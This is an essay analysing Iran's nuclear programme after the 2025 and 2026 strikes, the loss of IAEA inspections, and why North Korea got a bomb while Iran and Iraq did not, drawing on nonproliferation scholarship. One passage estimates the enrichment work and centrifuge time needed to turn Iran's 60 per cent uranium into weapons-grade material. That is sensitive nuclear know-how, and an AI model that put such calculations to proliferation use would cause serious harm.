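The political effects are easier to trace. When Fakhrizadeh died, Iran's parliament was already considering a bill to raise enrichment to 20 per cent and restrict inspections. It passed the bill within a week, over the objections of President Rouhani's government, and Iran took both steps early in 2021. Iran moved to 60 per cent after the sabotage at Natanz that April. In June 2021 an attack on a centrifuge workshop at Karaj destroyed one of the IAEA's cameras, and Iran kept the agency from replacing its equipment for about six months. Iran chose these responses, and it might have found other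 grounds for some of them. Still, by the end of 2021 the campaign to slow enrichment had helped lead Iran to enrich uranium to a higher level, with less monitoring by inspectors.

### The June 2025 campaign, site by site

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025. The United States joined for one night, on 22 June, and the fighting ended on 24 June.

| Site | What Iran did there | Who struck it, and with what | Damage |
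|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | Ran its largest enrichment plant, an underground hall with about 15,000 centrifuges, and a smaller plant above ground that enriched to 60 per cent | Israeli aircraft from 13 June; two American bunker-busting bombs on 22 June | The plant above ground and the power supply were destroyed. The sudden loss of power probably wrecked many of the machines underground |
| Fordow | Enriched to 60 per cent in halls some 80 to 90 metres inside a mountain | Twelve American bunker-busting bombs on 22 June; Israeli strikes on the access roads the next day | Very heavy damage is likely, but no inspector has been inside |
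| Isfahan | Converted uranium into gas for centrifuges, made fuel, and stored highly enriched uranium in tunnels | Israeli aircraft from 13 June; more than two dozen American cruise missiles on 22 June | The conversion and metal plants were badly damaged. The tunnel entrances were hit, but the tunnels themselves may have survived |

The United States joined in because of Fordow. The only conventional weapon with a good chance of reaching its underground halls was the GBU-57, a bomb of about 13.6 tonnes that only American B-2 bombers carry. Seven B-2s dropped 14 of these bombs. They aimed most of the Fordow bombs down two ventilation shafts. The Americans used none at Isfahan, reportedly because the tunnels there were too deep even for the GBU-57.

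Iran had 22 declared nuclear facilities. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the attacks affected seven that held nuclear material, along with the unfinished reactor at Arak. Thirteen others were unaffected, and the remaining one was a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that the agency has never seen.

The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that tracks nuclear programmes, calculated that the strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges at the three sites, as reported in Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). If so, Iran lost nearly every centrifuge it was known to have installed.

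### How long was the delay?

President Trump said the same night that the strikes had obliterated the enrichment sites. Two days later American news organisations reported a leaked assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm. It put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, and other estimates followed.

| Source | Date | Estimate | What it measured |
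|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency | Reported 24 June 2025 | A few months | How soon Iran could resume, from the first day or so of damage reports. The agency had low confidence in it |
| Israel's atomic energy commission | 25 June | Many years | Iran's ability to make weapons, provided it could not get at its nuclear material |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | 28 June | A matter of months | The time to get some centrifuges enriching again |
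| Pentagon spokesman | 2 July | One to two years, probably nearer two | The setback to the programme as a whole |
| Institute for Science and International Security | September | No length of time given | Whether the three bombed sites could still make weapons-grade uranium. It found "no identifiable route" |

Grossi and the Pentagon may both have been right, although politicians argued over their figures as if they contradicted each other. Iran could need two years to rebuild what it had at Natanz and Fordow, but only months to set up a few hundred centrifuges somewhere else.

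The smaller plant is the greater concern for making a bomb. Enriching uranium from 60 per cent to weapons grade takes only about 60 units of enrichment work per weapon, if the operators leave their waste at 20 per cent. That is about one per cent of the work needed when starting from natural uranium. A single group of 174 IR-6 centrifuges, one of Iran's faster types, can do perhaps 870 units a year. It could therefore produce enough for one weapon in about four weeks, using some 49 of the 440.9 kilograms that Iran had at 60 per cent.

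So the length of the delay depends less on the wrecked halls than on whether Iran can reach its uranium and still has a few hundred working centrifuges. Even before the war, inspectors could not have said whether Iran had centrifuges to spare, because they had already lost track of its centrifuge production.

After enrichment, Iran would still have to turn the uranium into metal and build a working device. The strikes hit its only known plants for making the metal and killed people who might have designed the device, which adds time. But a few bombs need only a small quantity of metal, which a laboratory might produce, so this delay is also uncertain.

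On balance, the Pentagon's figure is a fair estimate of how long Iran would need to restore its old programme, but it is a fair estimate of the time needed to make a first bomb only if Iran has no hidden plant.

### The plant and the uranium

The bombing forced inspectors to cancel their visit to the new Isfahan enrichment plant, and seventeen months later they still had not seen it. According to a confidential IAEA report quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency does not know the plant's exact location, its status, or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in the tunnels at Isfahan. The Institute for Science and International Security agrees in its *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, and thinks the complex was heavily damaged. In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that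 the plant had been "subjected to illegal military attacks" but did not say where it was, so the agency cannot verify the claim.

The highly enriched uranium is just as hard to trace. As the strikes began, Iran told the IAEA it had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials and promised to explain them in due time, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, but it has not done so. The agency and Western governments believe most of the uranium is intact, ThePrint reported in February 2026. Satellite pictures that month showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, and Grossi said in March that a significant amount of the uranium was probably inside. Iran refused the IAEA's request to visit.

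A few ordinary trucks could carry the whole stockpile. Uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in centrifuges, is a solid at room temperature, and 440.9 kilograms of uranium in that form weighs about 650 kilograms. It takes up about 130 litres, less than a bathtub holds, though for safety Iran would keep it in many small, well-separated containers.

The rest of the stockpile gets less attention, but inspectors have also lost track of 184.1 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 per cent and about six tonnes enriched to 5 per cent. The six tonnes would need far more enrichment, but could eventually yield several more bombs.

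Normally, the IAEA aims to check highly enriched uranium that is outside a reactor about once a month. By December 2026, nobody had checked Iran's for almost eighteen months. Even if Iran began cooperating fully, inspectors might not be able to restore a complete record of it. Suppose they weighed every container and found 400 kilograms, 40 less than expected. The missing uranium, nearly enough for a bomb after further enrichment, might be under collapsed rock at Fordow or in a hidden store. Before the bombing, Iran would have had trouble explaining such a shortfall. Now it could say the bombing buried the uranium, and inspectors could spend years trying to test that claim.

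### Iran's reasons and the Western reply

The IAEA stopped its inspections when the bombing began, and by the end of June 2025 it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Inspectors later returned to undamaged sites, but Iran kept them out of the bombed ones.

Iran and the agency came closest to restoring inspections on 9 September 2025, when Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo. It set out procedures for inspecting all declared sites and required Iran to report on the bombed ones. Iran took no steps to carry it out, according to an agency report cited in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. After snapback, Iranian officials called the agreement void. On 20 November the Board passed a resolution asking for information about the uranium,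 and Iran formally terminated the agreement the same day.

Iran has since argued consistently that attacks and continuing threats prevent normal inspections. In February 2026 it wrote to the IAEA that they had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". In November it gave three specific reasons: the attacks had caused the problem, American and Israeli leaders were still threatening more, and the United States, which sits on the IAEA's Board, would inevitably learn what the inspectors found and might use it to choose targets. Iran also pointed to a current American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. Reza Najafi, its ambassador to the agency, said that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV.

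The United States, Britain, France and Germany called this a "stonewalling strategy" at the Board's November meeting. They cited Grossi's statement that no technical reason prevented inspectors from returning (The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Grossi had told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)). In the agency's view, a member cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, even after being bombed.

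The Western governments are right about the law. Nothing in Iran's safeguards agreement lets it withhold reports because of an attack, and the agreement is most useful in these conditions. To make compliance easier, the IAEA offered in February 2026 to start by examining the Isfahan plant's design at an office in Tehran rather than at the site, but Iran did not accept.

But Iran's third reason is more than a pretext. The precise, verified location of the highly enriched uranium would be the most valuable target information its enemies could get, and one of them, the United States, has a seat on the Board. North Korea made a similar complaint in 1993 about inspections based on American satellite pictures, but its nuclear sites had not been bombed, while Iran has been through two bombing campaigns. The IAEA has long held that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international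 law, a position that Grossi repeated on the day the bombing started. The agency can promise confidentiality, but it cannot promise that the United States and Israel will not attack again.

The timing of the Board's finding added to the mistrust. In *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (2026), Alvira describes the finding as seeming to begin an escalation that ended in air strikes, and notes that Iran then turned against the IAEA politically. Israel had been preparing the attack for months, so the finding is very unlikely to have caused it. But Iran saw the Board declare it in breach on a Thursday and Israel bomb it the next day. Other governments deciding how much to tell inspectors will have noticed this too.

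In its November 2026 report to the Board, the IAEA asked Iran for less than it had before, encouraging "technical and gradual measures" that might allow inspectors to return. It repeated that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The only inspections that quarter had been at the Bushehr power plant, which the bombing did not damage. Bushehr is among the sites that matter least to a weapons programme, because it runs on low-enriched fuel. On 7 December Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that there were no IAEA inspectors in the country and that the Leader had not authorised talks (Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026)). He added that Iran would use its own expertise to rebuild the damaged plants.

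### The war of 2026

On 17 and 26 February 2026 American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva, with Grossi there to advise on verification. The mediator reported progress. On 27 February the IAEA told its members that it still could not verify the size of Iran's stockpile at the bombed sites or whether enrichment had stopped, according to AP's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) reports that the agency had also seen regular, unexplained activity at those sites. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February.

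The American government said its aims for the war included keeping Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, changing Iran's government, and responding to the killing of thousands of protesters that winter. Trump had said a few days earlier that Iran had restarted the nuclear programme he had previously described as obliterated. The first strikes killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. His religious ruling against nuclear weapons had been Iran's official reason for not building them, and it is uncertain whether the ruling still holds under his son and successor, Mojtaba Khamenei.

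The war was fought partly over the nuclear programme, but it did little damage to nuclear sites. The IAEA's satellite pictures show damage to the entrance buildings of the underground plant at Natanz, severe damage to the heavy water plant near Arak, and damage to a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor. Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post that there had been no major strikes on nuclear sites since June 2025. The pictures and the report are compatible, since the valuable targets had already been hit or were too deep. Reuters also found very little change between the agency's reports from just before the war and those of June, in an article that The Algemeiner published as *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change*.

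Because of the second war, the IAEA lost most of the access it still had in Iran after the first. Between the wars, Iran had been letting inspectors into its undamaged facilities. The agency again stopped work in the country on 28 February, and by June it had returned only to Bushehr.

### The June memorandum

Ceasefires in April led to a fourteen-point memorandum, which Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed on 17 June. The text, published by Iran Watch as *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), opens by declaring the "immediate and permanent termination" of military operations. Iran was to open the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes, and the United States was to lift its naval blockade. According to Axios's summary, *READ* (2026), Iran could also sell oil during 60 days of nuclear negotiations.

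The memorandum settled very little about the nuclear programme. An American official said it committed Iran to destroying the "nuclear dust", apparently meaning the highly enriched uranium left at the bombed sites (The Express Tribune's *What's in the MOU* (2026)). The memorandum left enrichment to a final deal, in return for which the United States would end all its sanctions and support ending the UN's, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*.

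The two sides disagreed about inspections within days. Grossi said the memorandum required Iran to admit the IAEA. An Iranian deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to do so (Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026)). Tehran's position was that key sites would stay closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*.

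A critic writing in Small Wars Journal (2026) objected that the memorandum reversed the order of the 2015 deal. The 2015 deal required Iran to act before the sanctions ended, whereas in 2026 the oil sales came first and the verified limits were to follow. The critic is right about the order, but the memorandum's main purpose was to stop a war and reopen the strait, and the early relief was temporary, so Washington could withdraw it.

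Nobody found out whether the nuclear part of the agreement would have worked. The ceasefire broke down on 8 July, three weeks after the signing, when Iran attacked commercial ships in the strait. By November the talks were deadlocked. The Pentagon estimated that the war had cost the United States $48.3 billion in military spending alone. Thousands of people had died, and the closure of the strait had caused the largest disruption to oil supplies on record.

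### The bills to leave the treaty

Iran's parliament had talked about leaving the NPT for years, and the talk became more serious after the IAEA's Board referred the country to the Security Council on 9 September 2026. Eleven days later a member of parliament, Hossein-Ali Haji Deligani, introduced a withdrawal bill under parliament's most urgent procedure. He argued that after two rounds of attacks, membership brought Iran only harm. John (2026) reported in *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty* that the bill's supporters tried to speed it through. At the end of the month a deputy speaker, Ali Nikzad, said that parliament would consider it (Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026)). In November another senior member called withdrawal a "serious national demand", according to Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026).

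Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of parliament's national security committee who opposed the bill, said that Iran would not leave the treaty because higher officials had directed otherwise, according to the Egyptian news site Vetogate (2026) in *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* ("Iranian parliamentary proposal to withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty"). He thought Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon, because merely announcing or debating an exit could do the country further harm. This was his own opinion, and parliament does not decide nuclear policy, but his reasoning fits how Iran has behaved. Withdrawal requires three months' notice, and giving notice would give the United States and Israel a reason to strike before the period ended. Iran can keep inspectors away from its important sites without withdrawing.

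If Iran did leave the treaty, it would have a better legal case than North Korea had. The "extraordinary events" that North Korea cited included a military exercise and a speech. Iran could say that one of the treaty's recognised nuclear-weapon states had bombed plants that were under IAEA inspection. Leaving would not erase Iran's existing breaches, but few governments could deny that the bombing was extraordinary.

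A threat to leave is also useful in bargaining, and some of the talk in parliament is surely meant for that purpose. Euronews thought the Republican defeat in the American midterm elections had made a new full-scale attack less likely for the moment, while Reuters reported growing speculation about fresh strikes. Iran's leaders can wait to see whether an attack comes.

### Was force worth it?

The case for the June 2025 strikes is stronger than many critics acknowledge. Before the strikes, Iran was perhaps a week or two from having enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb, and inspectors could only report it. Twelve days of bombing destroyed or disabled all three of Iran's working enrichment plants. Iranian officials say the country has not enriched uranium since. If that is true, it is the longest halt since 2006. The Security Council had demanded a halt for most of those years without result.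 No evidence has emerged that Iran has built a weapon.

The same strikes removed the means of checking whether that condition holds. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA could account for almost every kilogram of Iran's highly enriched uranium and would probably have noticed within days or weeks if Iran had begun to enrich it further. Iran's fastest route to a bomb would very likely take longer now, but nobody can say how much longer, and if Iran took it, other governments might first learn of it from a nuclear test. Whether this is an improvement depends on how likely Iran was to rush for a bomb while inspectors were watching, which it had not done in the about four years it had been close enough to try.

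The attacks probably worsened Iran's incentives, though this effect is the hardest to judge. Both came while talks were under way. The June 2025 attack came two days before the next round, and the February 2026 attack came two days after the most recent one. An Iranian official who favours a deal now has to explain why negotiating would protect the country. But Iran's leaders have also learned that their enemies can find and destroy large plants, and they may have concluded that rebuilding them would waste money. Eslami has promised to rebuild, but he would say so even if they had reached that conclusion.

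Delaying a nuclear programme by force is most useful if someone uses the time to reach an agreement. By the Pentagon's estimate, the delay from the June 2025 strikes ends between June 2026 and June 2027, if Iran started to rebuild at once. Most of that time has passed, and there is no agreement, no inspection of the bombed sites and no account of the uranium. The 2026 war used up nine months of it, did little further damage to the nuclear programme, and closed most of the sites that inspectors could still enter.

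It would also be harder to repeat the success of the 2025 strikes. Israel and the United States knew what to hit at Natanz and Fordow partly because inspectors had visited both plants for years and it was widely known what was in them. The targets that matter now are a stock of uranium that would fit in a few trucks and an enrichment plant whose location is unknown.

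## Why North Korea got the bomb and Iran has not

North Korea has dozens of nuclear warheads, while Iran, as far as outsiders know, has none. Other governments tried much the same measures on both.

| Instrument | Aim | Result in North Korea | Result in Iran | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Find forbidden work in time to act | Inspectors exposed the false declaration of 1992 but missed the enrichment programme | Inspectors accounted for nearly all the highly enriched uranium until June 2025 | Both governments came to see inspectors as scouts for their enemies |
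| Negotiated limits | Cap the programme in return for benefits | Plutonium production stopped for eight years | Breakout time stayed at about a year until 2019 | Each deal collapsed after Washington withheld benefits, and the programme then outgrew its old size |
| Sanctions | Make the programme cost more than it was worth | Legal exports collapsed, but enrichment capacity roughly doubled | Iran negotiated but kept enriching | North Korea turned to theft and arms sales, and Iran moved closer to Russia and China |
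| Military force | Destroy the plants, or frighten the government into stopping | The United States planned a strike in 1994 and did not carry it out | Air strikes disabled all three working enrichment plants in 2025 | Inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium |

None of this made either government give up its programme for good. The biggest difference between the two cases is that Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear plants, while nobody has bombed North Korea's.

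### The strike that did not happen in 1994

In the spring of 1994, American officials seriously considered attacking Yongbyon. William Perry, then Secretary of Defense, later wrote that they had been "prepared to risk a war to stop" North Korea's nuclear programme, as Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*.

South Korea would have suffered most of the damage. Seoul is about 50 kilometres from the border, within range of North Korean artillery. That April the South Korean defence minister, Rhee Byong Tae, told Perry that another war would leave his country "totally wiped out", according to documents released by the National Security Archive (2014), a research group in Washington. In another of the archive's releases, Perry confirms that the United States planned for war and understood that war "involves many casualties".

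The South Korean president, Kim Young-sam, learned of the plan in June. He summoned the American ambassador, then pleaded with President Clinton that a war would kill countless people and ruin the economy. Kim wrote in his memoir that he talked Clinton out of the strike at the last moment. He may have exaggerated his influence, because Jimmy Carter's visit to Pyongyang that month gave Clinton an alternative. Fourteen years later, according to a leaked American cable, Kim told a US diplomat that everyone would have been better off if the strike had gone ahead.

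### Who would pay for a war

Kim Young-sam's change of mind is central to *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)*, a June 2026 analysis from 38 North. It argues that the outcome depended mainly on whether the neighbouring country was willing to accept the consequences of a war. Kim and his two successors, Kim Dae-jung and Roh Moo-hyun, all ruled out force. Roh wrote that he had dissuaded the Americans from surgical strikes.

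Israeli governments made the opposite choice and attacked Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025 and 2026. They have followed the Begin Doctrine, under which Israel will not let a hostile neighbour acquire nuclear weapons. They expected worse consequences each time. Menachem Begin, the prime minister who ordered the 1981 attack, worried about his pilots and the new peace with Egypt. In 2007 Israel kept silent about its attack so that Syria's president could avoid retaliating. In 2025 Israel attacked even though its officials expected heavy civilian casualties.

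This argument explains the two countries' different outcomes, which a simple comparison of military threats does not. Much as North Korea could threaten Seoul with its guns, Iran could threaten to close the Strait of Hormuz, which Fuhrmann already listed among American worries more than a decade ago. But oil buyers all over the world would bear most of the cost of closing the strait, and Israel only a small part, whereas a North Korean bombardment would have hit the ally whose help Washington needed.

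But 38 North judges a government's will largely by whether that government attacked, then uses will to explain the attack. It also cites Kim's regret as evidence that he could have chosen differently, but he expressed that regret after North Korea had tested a bomb, when he no longer had to weigh the lives in Seoul. The claim that force was never an option for South Korea is also too strong. The three presidents in the analysis all took office after 1992, and Fuhrmann reports that South Korea seriously considered raiding Yongbyon as early as 1991.

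Israel's willingness to strike was not enough by itself in Iran either. Only American aircraft could carry the bombs that hit Fordow, so the U.S. decision to attack mattered more than 38 North suggests.

### The Chinese shelter

*North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds* (Miller and Narang, 2018) offers a rival explanation. It describes North Korea's approach as "sheltered pursuit", in which a state builds a bomb while a great power protects it from punishment. The protector need not want the programme to succeed. China twice refused to help North Korea build a weapon in the 1960s, but it blocked sanctions in 1993 and 1994 because it feared a collapse on its border. China's trade with North Korea rose sharply between 2006 and 2014, while sanctions were in force.

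Miller and Narang doubt that the artillery threat can explain much by itself. Iraq and Iran could also have hurt American allies, in some cases with chemical weapons, and neither got the bomb. They also point out that North Korea took the American threat seriously. Defectors said that Kim Jong Il, who then ran the armed forces, spent much of March 1993 in a bunker. North Korea continued its nuclear program anyway and agreed to freeze its reactor only when the United States offered something in return.

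Iran had much less protection than North Korea. Russia and China voted for UN sanctions on Iran from 2006 to 2010. They have since used their vetoes to help Iran, but a veto does not prevent a military attack. China has had a defence treaty with North Korea since 1961, while the partnership treaty that Russia and Iran signed in January 2025 does not commit either country to fight for the other.

Chinese protection explains well why the UN imposed no sanctions over the nuclear programme itself until after North Korea's first test. It is a less convincing explanation for 1994, when American officials planned a strike although they knew that China opposed even sanctions. Miller and Narang argue that the United States held back after 2002 because North Korea might already have had enough plutonium for several bombs.

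### Trade, secrecy and the choice to wait

North Korea's program also got further than Iran's before outsiders discovered it. In 1982 the CIA saw no basis for thinking that North Korea had the means to make a bomb, and the American government did not conclude that it was trying to until around 1989. By then North Korea was about to start separating plutonium, or had already started. Outsiders learned of Iran's main enrichment plant before it was running, which gave other governments years to respond.

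Iran was also more vulnerable to economic pressure. Iran Watch's *The Next North Korea?* (2024) summarises an October 2023 discussion in which former officials and analysts compared the two countries. The panel included Robert Gallucci, who negotiated the 1994 deal with North Korea. It observed that Iran relied on oil exports and thought its survival depended at least partly on its citizens' standard of living. North Korea needed less, cared less about its people's welfare and could fall back on China.

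The panel also thought that North Korea had taken a fairly direct path to the bomb, while Iran was hedging, which means acquiring the ability to build a weapon and then stopping. It saw good reasons for Iran to keep waiting, since building a bomb might provoke air strikes, deepen Iran's isolation and lead Saudi Arabia to get a bomb too. A bomb would also add little to Iran's security, because Iran faced no real threat of invasion and had strong armed partners across the region. Less than two years later, Iran was hit by air strikes even though it had not built a bomb.

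With two countries and at least five differences between them, nobody can prove which difference decided the outcome, and the factors mattered at different times. Before 2003, the danger to Seoul and the late discovery of the programme probably did most to protect North Korea from attack. Chinese protection kept economic pressure weak until after the first test. After that, the possibility that North Korea already had a weapon was a reason not to attack it. A neighbour's willingness to fight also matters, but it is hard to separate from how close its capital is to enemy artillery.

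### The states that never started

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) analyses countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American sanctions over nuclear weapons, and the cases of South Korea and Taiwan. Miller found that sanctions since the late 1970s had not stopped weapons programmes that were already under way, but that the threat of sanctions had deterred other governments from starting one.

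The threat became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress wrote penalties into law and the United States began to use them regularly. It works best on countries that depend on the United States for trade or protection, as South Korea and Taiwan did. Both gave up weapons programmes under American pressure.

This produces a selection effect, in which the cases people can observe differ systematically from the ones they cannot. Suppose twenty governments want a bomb. Sixteen depend on the United States and drop the idea for fear of sanctions. The other four depend on it very little, so they go ahead and continue even after they are sanctioned. Anyone who looks only at the sanctions Washington imposed will count four failures in four attempts, although the threat of sanctions worked on sixteen of the twenty governments.

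North Korea and Iran are the governments that the threat of punishment failed to deter, so we can infer little from their defiance about how an ordinary member of the NPT would respond to the same threat. Their defiance is still good evidence of how hard the remaining cases are.

Selection effects can also become an excuse, because defenders of any failed policy can claim successes that nobody saw. Miller's evidence against that suspicion is that nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since (Brown University, *Nicholas Miller*). Julia MacDonald reviewed Miller's later book in ISSF's *Roundtable 11-9* and found its argument about sanctions convincing.

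The timing does not show how much sanctions mattered, because in the same period the big exporters tightened their controls on nuclear technology and more countries joined the NPT. The files on South Korea and Taiwan are stronger evidence, because they show what those governments feared. But both countries relied on the United States for their defence, and may have feared losing that protection more than losing trade.

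Iran only partly fits Miller's theory. After 1979 it depended little on the United States, and the theory correctly predicts that such a country might start a programme. But Iran sold oil to countries whose banks and refiners needed American business, and the 2012 sanctions hurt Iran through those countries. A state that has cut its own ties with the United States can therefore still be vulnerable through its customers.

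### When governments attack, and what it achieves

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a government attacked another country's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They found no support for their expectation that fear of retaliation or international condemnation might hold governments back. Governments were more likely to attack if they thought the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. Fuhrmann adds that the risk also rises if the two countries have fought wars before or if the target has an authoritarian government.

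The finding supports 38 North's view that a frightened government will accept severe consequences. That makes South Korea's restraint hard to explain, since it had fought a terrible war against an authoritarian neighbour. Fuhrmann himself writes that the likely consequences of an attack helped restrain the United States from bombing China in the 1960s and North Korea in 1994, although most measures of those consequences had no statistically significant effect. Attacks are so rare that the statistics could easily miss a real effect, so the documents from 1994 are better evidence about that year's decision.

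*Attacking the Atom*, a companion study by Kreps and Fuhrmann, examined whether 16 attacks on nuclear programmes between 1942 and 2007 worked. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective, because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. In the 1991 Gulf War, for instance, some Iraqi nuclear facilities escaped because the United States did not know they existed.

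The attacks that worked came long before the target was close to a bomb. Attacks that early are also the hardest to justify legally, because the threat is still distant.

Governments also tend to attack only when they expect to succeed. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, for example, each had one vital building. The 16 attacks therefore probably make force look more effective than it would be against a typical programme, and we can learn little from them about what a strike on Yongbyon would have done.

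Before the 2025 strikes, Fuhrmann and Kreps wrote in Good Authority that attacking Iran was unlikely to work because Iran had spread its programme over many sites. They underestimated how much Israel and the United States could destroy in twelve days. But their broader finding about missing information has held up well, since the attackers apparently failed to destroy the enriched uranium and nobody has publicly located all of it.

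### Iraq after Osirak

The most closely studied attack took place on 7 June 1981, when eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Iran had bombed the same site the previous September and done little damage. For years many Western officials credited the Israeli raid with stopping Saddam Hussein from getting the bomb.

The reactor was a poor route to a weapon. A bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* collects estimates of how much the reactor could have made in a year: one kilogram (the CIA), two (the Iraqis), four (the French) and eight (the Israelis). Iraq would also have had to hide the work from French technicians on site every day. Producing enough for one weapon would have meant moving highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool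 about 1,200 times. If the French had noticed, they could have stopped supplying fuel.

After the raid, Saddam released Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention and told him to build a weapon in secret. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the NPT, telling him, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." IAEA inspectors kept visiting the ruined reactor while Iraq worked on enrichment elsewhere.

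In August 1981 State Department officials wrote that Israel's raid on Iraq's reactor had set the nuclear programme back temporarily but might have made Iraq want a bomb more, according to an assessment quoted in The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021).

The analyst Jeremy Tamsett makes the best argument for the raid. In Reiter's summary, Tamsett argues that losing Osirak forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which proved much harder, and that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Reiter disagrees, arguing that inspectors would have blocked the plutonium route anyway and that Iraq had not yet solved other weapon design problems. By August 1990, Iraq had one working centrifuge and planned to build 1,000. Jafar expected to have enough uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994.

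Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which uses new Iraqi sources, finds that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower technical route, as Tamsett says, but also set off a secret weapons programme where none had existed. Ten years later, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

Reiter disagrees about the starting point, saying that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon. His source is Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi scientist whom Saddam's son-in-law called a professional liar, so Braut-Hegghammer's version seems more reliable. On either account, Saddam put far more into the programme after the raid. But Iraq was also fighting a long war with Iran, which alone might have led it to expand its weapons work.

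The 1991 war and the inspections that followed it ended Iraq's nuclear programme, so it is misleading to say that Israeli force stopped Iraq. The war began because Saddam invaded Kuwait, which had nothing to do with Osirak. Fields, in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, thinks that without the invasion Iraq could well have been able to build a weapon by the middle or late 1990s.

Syria is a better example for 38 North's argument, because there is no public evidence that it rebuilt the reactor Israel destroyed in 2007. But civil war broke out in Syria in 2011, so its government had little chance to try again.

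Braut-Hegghammer thinks the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the programme is. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief from October 2011, she suggests that a country with little more than a research reactor may decide that starting again would cost too much. A country that can already make its own nuclear material can rebuild faster and has more people with a stake in rebuilding. She warns that bombing Iran could speed up its pursuit of a weapon.

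There is no public evidence so far that this has happened. But outsiders did not discover the scale of Iraq's secret programme until ten years after Osirak. Inspectors have been shut out of Iran's bombed sites for less than eighteen months, so the lack of evidence is not very reassuring.

### Does only a finished bomb protect a regime?

Many people conclude from these cases that Kim Jong Un was right and the Iranians were fools to stop. A good deal of history supports this view. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after 1991, and the United States invaded it in 2003. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and eight years later a NATO air campaign helped overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. Iran accepted strict limits in 2015, lost the promised sanctions relief in 2018, and has since been through two bombing campaigns, the second of which began with the killing of its Supreme Leader. North Korea built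 the bomb, and its ruling family is still in power. In 2003, its officials were already citing the American wars in Yugoslavia, Afghanistan and Iraq as reasons to go nuclear.

Miller takes part of this argument seriously. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), he writes that a threat deters only if the other government believes it can avoid punishment by complying. The United States punished all four countries even after they took steps to limit their programmes. The first strikes on Iran came six years after the paper, during negotiations, and must have made American assurances less believable.

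But the argument is based only on a government that survived the attempt. Miller and Narang count ten successes among the 30 or so states that have started nuclear weapons programmes. North Korea succeeded with a rival's capital within range of its guns, a neighbouring great power that feared its collapse, and a programme that others discovered late. Few governments have even one of these advantages. Libya had none, and its programme was so badly run that Gaddafi might well not have had a bomb in 2011 even if he had kept the programme.

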